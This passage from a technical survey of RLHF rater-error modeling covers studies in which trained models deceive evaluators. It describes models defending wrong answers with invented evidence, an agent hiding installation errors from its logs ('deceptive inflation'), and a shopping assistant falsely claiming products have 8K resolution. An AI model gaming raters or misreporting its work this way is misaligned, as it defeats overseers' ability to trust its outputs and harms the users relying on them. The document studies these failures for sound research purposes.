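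Correcting the reward for a named feature is most defensible when there is evidence that the feature leads raters to misjudge something they care about. The fact checks provide this evidence for assertiveness, but no comparable check in Hosking and colleagues' study shows how much of the preference for length is a mistake. Such corrections also leave in the reward any features that nobody has thought to name.

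### Evaluators before and after RLHF

So far $b$ has been a fixed property of each answer, but training changes which answers a model gives. Training it to score well will move it toward answers with a large $b$, and people should then find its mistakes harder to catch than they did before training.

Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not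 know which version of the model they were judging.

For the reading task, the researchers used one reward based on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and vote between two models' answers. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Because they found that people mostly wrote simple tests, they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

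| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rise of 18.3 points |

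The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false approvals doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Nobody had asked for these habits, but the training rewarded output that won people's approval or passed simple tests, and the habits made that more likely.

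The Chatbot Arena result is the most informative about shared bias. The website's voters had compared answers to all sorts of prompts, and a different group judged the reading answers. If the voters' weaknesses had been peculiar to them, we would not expect training a model on their votes to make it more convincing to other people on a different task.

The study used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and now old, and its evaluators worked under tight time limits, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in current systems. A more capable model might gain reward by getting more answers right or by defending wrong ones better. The evaluators could at least see the whole answer, unlike raters who cannot see everything a system did.

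### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

The derivation at the start assumes that raters have some reward $r$ to which a bias is added. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions on subjects they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the wording brought to mind. They argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

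Researchers looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

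Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to a lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the proportions don't mean that most PRISM ratings lack a real opinion behind them. Both collections also use numerical scales. A person who uses the scale differently over time might still choose consistently between two answers side by side, which was one reason OpenAI's researchers moved from scores to choices in 2019.

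Random answers from people with no opinion would mostly add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms also skews ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of removing raters, but in the body it is the difference between the two groups. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

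Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. High ratings and consistency would then go together even if inconsistency had no effect on judgment. Removing any group of raters, even a random one, would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

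They expect people to have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, and don't claim that all ratings are suspect. They propose that real preferences should stay the same over time and across rewordings, fit with a person's related views, and predict what the person does. Asking some raters the same question twice would be an easy way to begin checking.

However, a biased rater can pass most of these tests. Someone who always overvalues confident answers by 1.5 will still do so next month and under a different wording. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who interpret "helpful" in their own way but do so consistently. Keeping only the consistent raters would remove much of the noise but leave this bias, and the reward model would learn it.

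## Modeling what raters believe, 2024–2026

A rater who compares two written answers can see everything the language model produced. When a system runs commands or reads web pages, much of its work happens out of view, and the rater has to guess what it did from a log or a summary. The logistic rule omits this guess and treats each choice as a judgment of what the system did, although the rater could judge only what they believed it did.

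Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put raters' beliefs back into the choice rule. They worked out what standard training learns when raters see only part of a system's work, and whether a learner given the raters' beliefs would do better.

### Comparing what probably happened

Let $\xi$ be the full record of what a system did, $G(\xi)$ its total reward, and $o$ the part of it that the rater sees. After seeing $o$, the rater gives each possible record a probability $B(\xi \mid o)$. They value what they see at the total reward they expect,

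$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\,G(\xi),$$

and prefer $o$ to $o'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')]\big)$.

The belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ has a row for every observation and a column for every possible record, and each row adds up to 1. The rater's beliefs don't have to be reasonable. If the rater sees everything, each row contains a single 1 and the formula reduces to the usual logistic rule.

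Evans and colleagues modeled a person choosing where to eat as having this kind of belief, and inferred the belief together with the person's tastes. Lang and colleagues model the rater as having it, and treat the belief as already known instead of inferring it.

In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can run the installation normally or add a command that hides error messages. The table shows part of the belief matrix, for records in which the agent has already installed the drivers. The bottom row gives the true rewards, which are 1 lower for hiding a failure than for showing it.

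| What the log shows about CUDA | Agent stopped | Failed, error hidden | Failed, error shown | Succeeded, normal logging | Succeeded, error hiding on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Total reward* | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 | 11 |

If a log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have sensibly stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error. A rater who thinks these equally likely expects a reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$. A log that shows an error is worth −4, so at $\beta = 1$ the rater picks the log without an error 88% of the time, even when the agent hid a failure and the true reward is −5.

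Standard training takes these choices at face value and assigns a silent log a value of −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, installing with errors hidden appears to earn $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$ on average, compared with 3.5 for installing openly. The trained agent therefore hides errors, although doing so actually earns an average of 3.

A suspicious rater doesn't necessarily prevent this. A rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values it at −3.8, still slightly above the −4 of a visible error. The agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained agent's behavior switched exactly at this threshold.

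The problem would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know that this agent always attempts the installation, so a silent log could only mean a hidden failure, worth −5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since a rater with that much knowledge could judge the policy without seeing any logs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

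For each record, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's expected reward exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for their averages over the records that a policy produces, $J$ for the policy's true average reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the average reward it appears to earn. Then

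$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues say a policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. The agent that hides errors meets it when compared with an agent that installs openly. Half its attempts fail, and the rater overestimates each failure by 3, so its $E^+$ is 1.5, while the open agent's is zero.

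A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $E^-$ but also a lower $J$, because it gives up real reward to avoid looking bad. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values stopping at −4.4. An attempt that shows in the log earns −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Standard training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the log will show what it did. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

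They prove that if the same record always produces the same log, at least one of these faults must appear whenever the best-looking policy is not truly optimal and the truly best policy does not look optimal. This follows from the equation above. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $E^+ - E^-$ must rise, which means the rater overestimates more or underestimates less. The same argument applies to direct preference optimization.

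### Giving the learner the belief matrix

A learner that knows $\mathbf{B}$ can search for rewards that explain the rater's choices given what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on the CUDA task and on a second task, in which the agent has installed Python and can either try to install the NumPy library or stop. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as not trying. Verbose logging also records success, but the user dislikes the extra output. Relative to stopping, success is worth 5 with normal logging and 4 with verbose logging, and failure is worth −1.

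The table shows what each learner's agent did. Figures in parentheses are the true reward it lost compared with the best action.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Best action | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% a hidden failure | Install openly | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% a hidden failure | Stop | Installs openly (3.5) | Stops |
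| NumPy, 50% | 90% a quiet success | Install with normal logging | Stops (2) | Installs with normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% a quiet success | Install with normal logging | Installs with verbose logging (0.5) | Installs with normal logging |

In the NumPy task, the learner can calculate the value of stopping from other logs that the rater has no doubts about. If that value is zero, and a rater who gives a quiet success a 10% chance values the silent log at 0.5, then a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. A rater who gives it a 90% chance values the same log at 4.5, and 4.5/0.9 is also 5. The learner therefore infers the same reward from both raters, even though they choose quite differently.

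This correction doesn't work in the CUDA task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched on error hiding, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. With the even split in the belief matrix above, the rater would make the same choices if both kinds were worth 11 as if success were worth 1 with error hiding off and 21 with it on. A learner that settled on 1 and 21 would hide errors even with a perfect model of the rater.

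Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of ambiguity left once the beliefs are known. Another total-reward function $\tilde G$ fits all the choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is itself a sum of rewards for the states the system passes through. In other words, we can change the rewards without changing any choice as long as the expected value of every log stays the same, apart from a shift common to all of them.

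The ambiguity is also present in the second row of the table, where Lang and colleagues attribute the belief-aware learner's success in finding the best action to luck. In another of their examples, some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behavior than ignoring beliefs. The tests therefore support only the conclusion that an exact belief model can help when it leaves little ambiguity. The learner received the simulated rater's beliefs and exact choice probabilities, neither of which a developer would have.

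### From whole records to features

A belief matrix needs a column for every possible record. If an agent takes 20 steps and each can turn out in ten ways, the matrix has $10^{20}$ columns, which is more than anyone could fill in. Raters also don't think in terms of every possible record.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. A record truly has feature $k$ to the extent $\lambda_k(\xi)$, and a rater who sees $o$ believes that the feature is present to the extent $\epsilon_k(o)$. If $w_k$ is how much the rater likes the feature, then

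$$G(\xi) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\xi)\,w_k, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,w_k.$$

The first sum is the true reward and the second is the score the rater gives. A *human belief model* consists of the features, the functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and anything known in advance about the weights. The main theory assumes that raters can report the score $G_{\text{obs}}$ as a number, and an appendix extends the theory to choices.

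One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a rater who overlooks a flaw in a program. Suppose, for illustration, that a working program is worth 2 points and a security flaw subtracts 3. Two working programs have the same flaw, but the rater notices it in only one, so they score that program −1 and the other 2. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that the rater noticed everything treats the programs as identical, with an average score of 0.5. If it has already learned from other programs that working code is worth 2, it infers that the flaw subtracts only 1.5. An algorithm that is given what the rater noticed infers the full penalty of 3 from the first program, then corrects the second program's score from 2 to −1.

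If the rater had noticed neither flaw, their scores would not depend on how much they mind flaws, and a reward function that favored flaws would fit the scores equally well. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true reward whenever the real features of every possible record are a weighted sum of the features that the rater perceived in the examples they judged. They call such a belief model *complete*. Raters can misjudge many of the examples, as long as their perceptions vary enough overall.

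Knowing something about the weights can reduce the number of examples needed. For instance, if a child rates stories that differ in four features, including scariness and moral lessons, it normally takes four ratings to find the four weights. Three are enough if we know that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness.

### Covering the rater's features

Developers don't have a list of the features that raters use, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. One model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true rewards and rater scores that the other can produce. If a model covers the rater's real belief model and is also complete, a learner that uses it will infer the correct reward.

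Suppose a rater cares about security flaws in general, while the developer's model treats flaws in password handling and in memory handling as separate features. The developer's model covers the rater's because it can give both features the same weight. However, it may also require raters to notice at least one flaw of each type. More detailed models are more likely to cover the truth, but they can need more informative feedback to become complete.

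Lang and Forré propose foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots, as a source of covering models. Research on sparse autoencoders has found that linear maps can translate a language model's internal representations into features that people recognize. Lang and Forré prove that a linear translation from a model's features to a rater's is enough for covering, provided the same translation works both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. A developer could then use an adapted foundation model to supply $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and train a predictor of the raters' scores on top of it.

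The requirement about beliefs looks harder to meet than the one about facts. A network's representation of a program might well include a security flaw, but to represent the rater's belief, the developer also needs a version of that representation that omits the flaw exactly when the rater would overlook it. The results on sparse autoencoders suggest that networks encode features people understand, but they are not evidence that networks can reproduce raters' mistakes. Lang and Forré describe their work as theoretical and the proposal as preliminary. They prove the conditions for completeness and covering and illustrate them with small constructed examples.

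### What the rater expects to happen next

A rater can see a whole clip correctly and still be wrong about what happens after it ends. The standard formula treats whatever the rater expects to happen next as reward earned within the clip, as it did in the driving game Enduro.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate the two by scoring a clip of $T$ steps as

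$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The sum is the reward earned during the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the reward the rater expects after the clip, given its final state, and this expectation can be wrong. The two terms together are called the *bootstrapped return*.

They illustrate it with a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Clip B takes two steps. The standard formula at $\beta = 1$ predicts that raters pick A 73% of the time, whatever they believe about the grid. But a rater might wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure. If they expect a further reward of 9 after clip A and 7 after clip B (invented figures), the scores become −1 + 9 = 8 and −2 + 7 = 5, and the predicted chance that they pick A rises to 95%.

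An alternative formula scores each action against the best available one. If a learner uses this formula and its model of the grid correctly excludes wraparound, it can explain the strong preference for A only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, so it would send the robot there. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to $V$ without changing the reward for steps and treasure.

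Choices can separate $r$ from $V$. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels, so the rater's preference depends only on the reward within the clips. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, if a pair $(r, V)$ reproduces a person's preferences between clips, then $r$ also reproduces their preferences between complete futures. The axioms are that some reward function describes what the person wants in the long run, and that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in one consistent way. The person's beliefs about the world can be wrong, and the learner doesn't need to know them.

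This brings back much of what Reddy and colleagues modeled in 2018, but Marklund and Van Roy don't need tasks with known rewards, because $V$ captures the raters' false beliefs. They report computational results in which their method recovered the reward from choices based on such beliefs. The method also works for raters who don't look ahead at all, since $V$ can then be zero everywhere.

However, the theorem requires the person to believe that what happens in a clip has only a temporary effect on the future. Someone who thinks a clip ends with the robot permanently broken doesn't satisfy this condition. The method also assumes that raters correctly perceive what happens in the clip, which the CUDA rater did not. It is also harder to apply to language models. If the state is the whole conversation so far, no two different conversations end in the same state, so the comparison in which $V$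 cancels can't be made.

### What raters think the system can do

The outcome after a clip also depends on how well the trained system performs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects a perfect driver prefers the cliff road. If training on that preference produces a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

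In their model, the probability that a rater prefers the first of two clips is

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{clip 1}} \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than what the system would normally do in state $s$. The rater calculates it for the policy they imagine the trained system will follow. Raters are predicting a machine's later actions, much as the donut buyers Alice and Beth had to predict their own.

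According to Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is whichever one leads the rater to give the comparisons that produce the best system after training. With unlimited noiseless comparisons and a system capable of perfect behavior, raters should assume perfection. A limited system may turn out better if they don't. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$, the paper's bound on the trained system's average reward is

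$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J^*$ is the best reward that any answers to the same comparisons could lead to. At $\gamma = 0.9$, misjudging an action by 1 can cost up to 10.

The main theorem applies to noiseless comparisons of single steps and to a policy that stores a separate action for every state and follows every comparison. An appendix allows for noise. The proof also appears to assume that the ideal belief matches the true values of the trained system's actions, though the definition requires only that the belief lead to the right comparisons. A belief could rank two actions correctly while making them look almost equally good, and a tiny change in it could then reverse the ranking and cause a large loss in true value.

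Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. A fixed share of the agent's moves was random, and simulated raters assumed either the true share or a different one. The table gives the average reward after training when raters assumed no random moves and when they assumed the true share.

| True share of random moves | Raters assumed none | Raters assumed the true share |
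|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs raised the average reward by about 1.1 at 0.5 and by about 0.4 at 0.3, but lowered it by about 1.6 at 0.1. These results modestly support the theory. A developer who told raters to assume a perfect system would have lost little reward in most of these cases.

The study with people tested whether their beliefs about a system affect their choices. Participants watched 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues analyzed 46 in each group, using only answers given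 with extreme confidence.

Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the good drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. A crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. Participants' written comments about the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, which favors the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car, though GPT-4 scored the comments using a prompt about safety.

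Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and regularly showing them representative recordings of its current behavior, rather than estimating raters' beliefs and correcting for them. This makes their approach closer to assisted evaluation, such as debate, than to error modeling. They warn that selectively chosen recordings could manipulate raters.

### An unknown belief in place of an unknown reward

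One objection is that modeling beliefs only shifts the problem from learning what raters want to learning what they believe. Raters' choices reveal the two only in combination. In the NumPy task, a rater who values a silent log at 0.5 could think that a quiet success is worth 5 and has a 10% chance, or that it is worth 1 and has a 50% chance. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem shows that the same problem arises with any unknown source of error.

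Lang and colleagues prove that when a correct belief matrix would leave no ambiguity, small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Even small errors can change what the system does, however. If the rater gives a quiet success a 10% chance and the developer assumes 20%, the learner infers a value of 2.5 instead of 5. The learner infers 4 for a cluttered success, so the agent goes back to verbose logging.

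Lang and Forré address the objection. They point out that a belief model always exists, since we can use a single feature called "goodness" and say that raters score each record by how much goodness they think it has. But writing down that model would require knowing the reward in advance. They therefore argue that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to know than the reward and makes the reward easy to find from the feedback. They call these conditions philosophical assumptions and offer the foundation-model proposal as a reason to think both could hold.

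Developers can often check beliefs about facts, unlike cravings and other biases. They can ask a rater how likely it is that a silent log conceals a failure, or show the full record afterward and see whether the rater's judgment changes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations of full records with many cheap evaluations of partial ones. In the NumPy task, a single evaluation of a fully visible quiet success would show that the rater values it at 5. Since the rater values the silent log at 0.5, they must have given a quiet success a 10% chance. As with Reddy and colleagues' method, this helps only if the beliefs carry over to other tasks and raters.

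The objection still holds for raters who lack the skill to judge the system's work, such as someone checking a difficult proof, because full records don't help them. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the system about whatever matters to the reward, but getting a system to reliably report the information it has is an unsolved problem.

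## Modeling raters' attention, biases and foresight, 2024–2026

Even a rater who sees everything a system did may miss a difference that takes effort to find, fall for a well-known fallacy, or approve advice without considering what will happen when someone follows it. Since 2024, several groups have proposed ways to handle such errors in language-model training. Some proposals change the choice rule, and others change what the rater sees or how much each label counts.

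### Prospect theory as a loss function

Robotics researchers used prospect theory in 2020 to predict cautious drivers. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models with a training method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization. The method learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so nobody has to compare answers in pairs.

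Let $u = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$ measure how much training has raised the probability of an answer above its starting value. KTO maximizes the average of

$$v = \begin{cases} w_{+}\,\sigma(s(u - z_0)) & \text{if the answer was marked good} \\ w_{-}\,\sigma(s(z_0 - u)) & \text{if it was marked bad.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the model it started from, and represents the quality a person has come to expect. The parameter $s$ sets how quickly the value levels off, and $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$ set the weights of good and bad answers.

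KTO keeps little of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's value curve with the logistic function because the original made training numerically unstable. They dropped the distortion of probabilities because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. KTO can still represent loss aversion through separate weights for losses and gains, but it sets both to 1 by default. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

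When the weights differ, they depend on the dataset, whereas a rater's loss aversion does not depend on how many thumbs-ups a researcher collected. For a dataset with one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $w_{+}$ between 10 and 15 and $w_{-} = 1$. After adjusting for such imbalances, they found that giving slightly more weight to good answers worked better on most benchmarks. Loss aversion would instead give more weight to bad answers.

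A more basic reason to doubt that KTO models raters is that its formula does not give the probability of a thumbs-up. It applies a curve to changes in the language model's probabilities, which no rater sees, and then maximizes the result. The 2020 robotics model does give the probability that a person with certain payoffs will make a certain choice, so in principle a learner could work backward from choices to payoffs. Even if KTO's curve did describe how people feel about answers, KTO would be training a model to please loss-averse people rather than correcting for their loss aversion.

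Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO a "human-aware" loss, but their definition mainly requires a value that never falls as reward rises above a reference point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) meets the definition too, although its derivation uses no psychology beyond the logistic rule. In a footnote, Ethayarajh and colleagues say they don't mean that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behavior.

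The borrowed curve trains models well. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell to 49.5% when the reference point was removed, and to 42.0% when the curve was replaced with a straight line.

One likely reason is that the curve gives little weight to surprising labels. Suppose someone marks an answer as good when the model places it far below the reference point, with $s(u - z_0) = -5$. The slope of the logistic curve there is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at its steepest, so the label has almost no effect. In DPO, the slope for a label that contradicts the model by the same amount is 0.99. Adding the 10% lapse rate from 2017 would reduce that to 0.11. KTO therefore recovers some of the protection against stray clicks that OpenAI's researchers dropped in 2019. It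 doesn't protect against a bias that raters share, because biased labels stop being surprising once the model has learned the bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that KTO may ignore labels that are correct but hard to learn from.

### Reliability that depends on the question

Raters make more mistakes on some questions than on others, and a reward model can account for this. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model based on how closely they expect a rater's answer to match the rater's true preferences. Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this method as varying $\beta$ with the estimated difficulty of the comparison. The estimate can come from clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction.

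Using a smaller $\beta$ on hard questions can help, even though no positive $\beta$ changes which answer a rater appears to prefer, because a reward model learns general features and can apply what it learns from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose that the only feature is factual accuracy. Raters pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. If $\beta = 1$ for every question, the model fits the overall rate of 65% and gives accuracy a weight of 0.62. If $\beta = 0.1$ on the hard questions, the weight rises to about 2.0, close to the 2.2 that the easy questions alone would give.

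This agrees with Singhal and colleagues, who report that when raters were likely to be unreliable, their method learned preferences that put more weight on characteristics such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. The benefit depends on the feature having the same weight in easy and hard questions. If the network can treat hard questions separately, it will fit the 40% there with a gap of $\log(0.4/0.6)/0.1 \approx -4.1$, which favors inaccurate answers more strongly than the gap it would learn with $\beta = 1$.

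Using a single $\beta$ for each question also discounts everyone's answers to it equally, so a statistician who gets a tricky probability question right loses as much influence as the people who get it wrong.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Comparisons can also be hard because the important difference appears only later. When a person rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation, they rate the outcome they expect, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgment.

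Their main example is a shopping assistant that can see a table of prices and features for three products. The customer has one requirement and has to ask about the features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. A product that meets the requirement is worth the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest of them is worth 1.

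Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant falsely recommends one as the cheapest 8K set, a trusting customer expects a value of 1 and gets −1. If it tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. At $\beta = 1$, a rater who judges by expectations prefers the false answer 73% of the time, and a rater who knows the outcomes prefers the true answer equally often.

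Liang and colleagues trained assistants on both immediate and hindsight feedback. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the value customers actually received fell below zero. One assistant learned to falsely claim that products had 8K resolution. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and actual value rose together.

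They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who each had one of ten shopping tasks. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
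|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the one that served customers better. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value people received. The differences in the other rows are large and unlikely to be due to chance variation among participants. However, the assistants' answers were written in advance, so the results depend on how the two models handled ten tasks. The raters used in training were also simulated. The study therefore shows that an assistant trained on a simulated rater's expectations serves real people worse, but not how strongly real raters' expectations would distort training.

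Liang and colleagues keep the ordinary training methods but change what the rater knows, so their proposal is closer to assisted evaluation than to IRL's short-horizon planners. In hindsight simulation, a world model predicts the future, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return lets raters guess about it and tries to separate the guess from the reward. As long as the world model's prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant cannot raise its reward by making the customer too optimistic, even when the world model contains errors.

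Errors in the world model still affect what the assistant learns. If the model wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy cures back pain, raters will approve of advice to take it. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to check a purchase against a table, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulation.

Uncertain outcomes raise another problem, which hardly arises in the shopping task. Suppose that cautious advice is always worth 0, while risky advice is worth 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest. The risky advice has an expected value of −1.1, so a rater with accurate foresight prefers caution 75% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A rater who sees one simulated outcome for each piece of advice usually sees the risky advice succeed, and prefers it 66% of the time overall. The logistic rule then scores the risky advice higher, because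 even a very bad outcome counts as only one comparison against it. Showing raters several outcomes at once, or asking them to score each outcome numerically, would reduce the problem.

### Discounting labels that look biased

Knowing the consequences doesn't help a rater who makes an error of reasoning. In a well-known example, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

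Horter and colleagues ask an AI judge to estimate the probability $D$ that a particular label reflects a bias of this kind. They then set the rationality coefficient for that label to

$$\beta = \sigma(k(\theta - D)),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. On their larger dataset they used $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$. A label with $D = 0.3$ gets $\beta = 0.95$, and one with $D = 0.5$ gets $\beta = 0.05$. Because $D$ describes the answer that the rater chose, a rater who avoids the fallacy keeps a high $\beta$ on the same question.

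This is what allows the method to overturn a majority. Take one pair of answers, with one correct label for every three biased ones, and let $\Delta$ be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased answer. If correct labels have $\beta = 1$ and biased labels have $\beta = \beta_B$, the loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) - 3 \log \sigma(-\beta_B \Delta),$$

and its slope is

$$L'(\Delta) = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)) + 3\beta_B\,\sigma(\beta_B \Delta).$$

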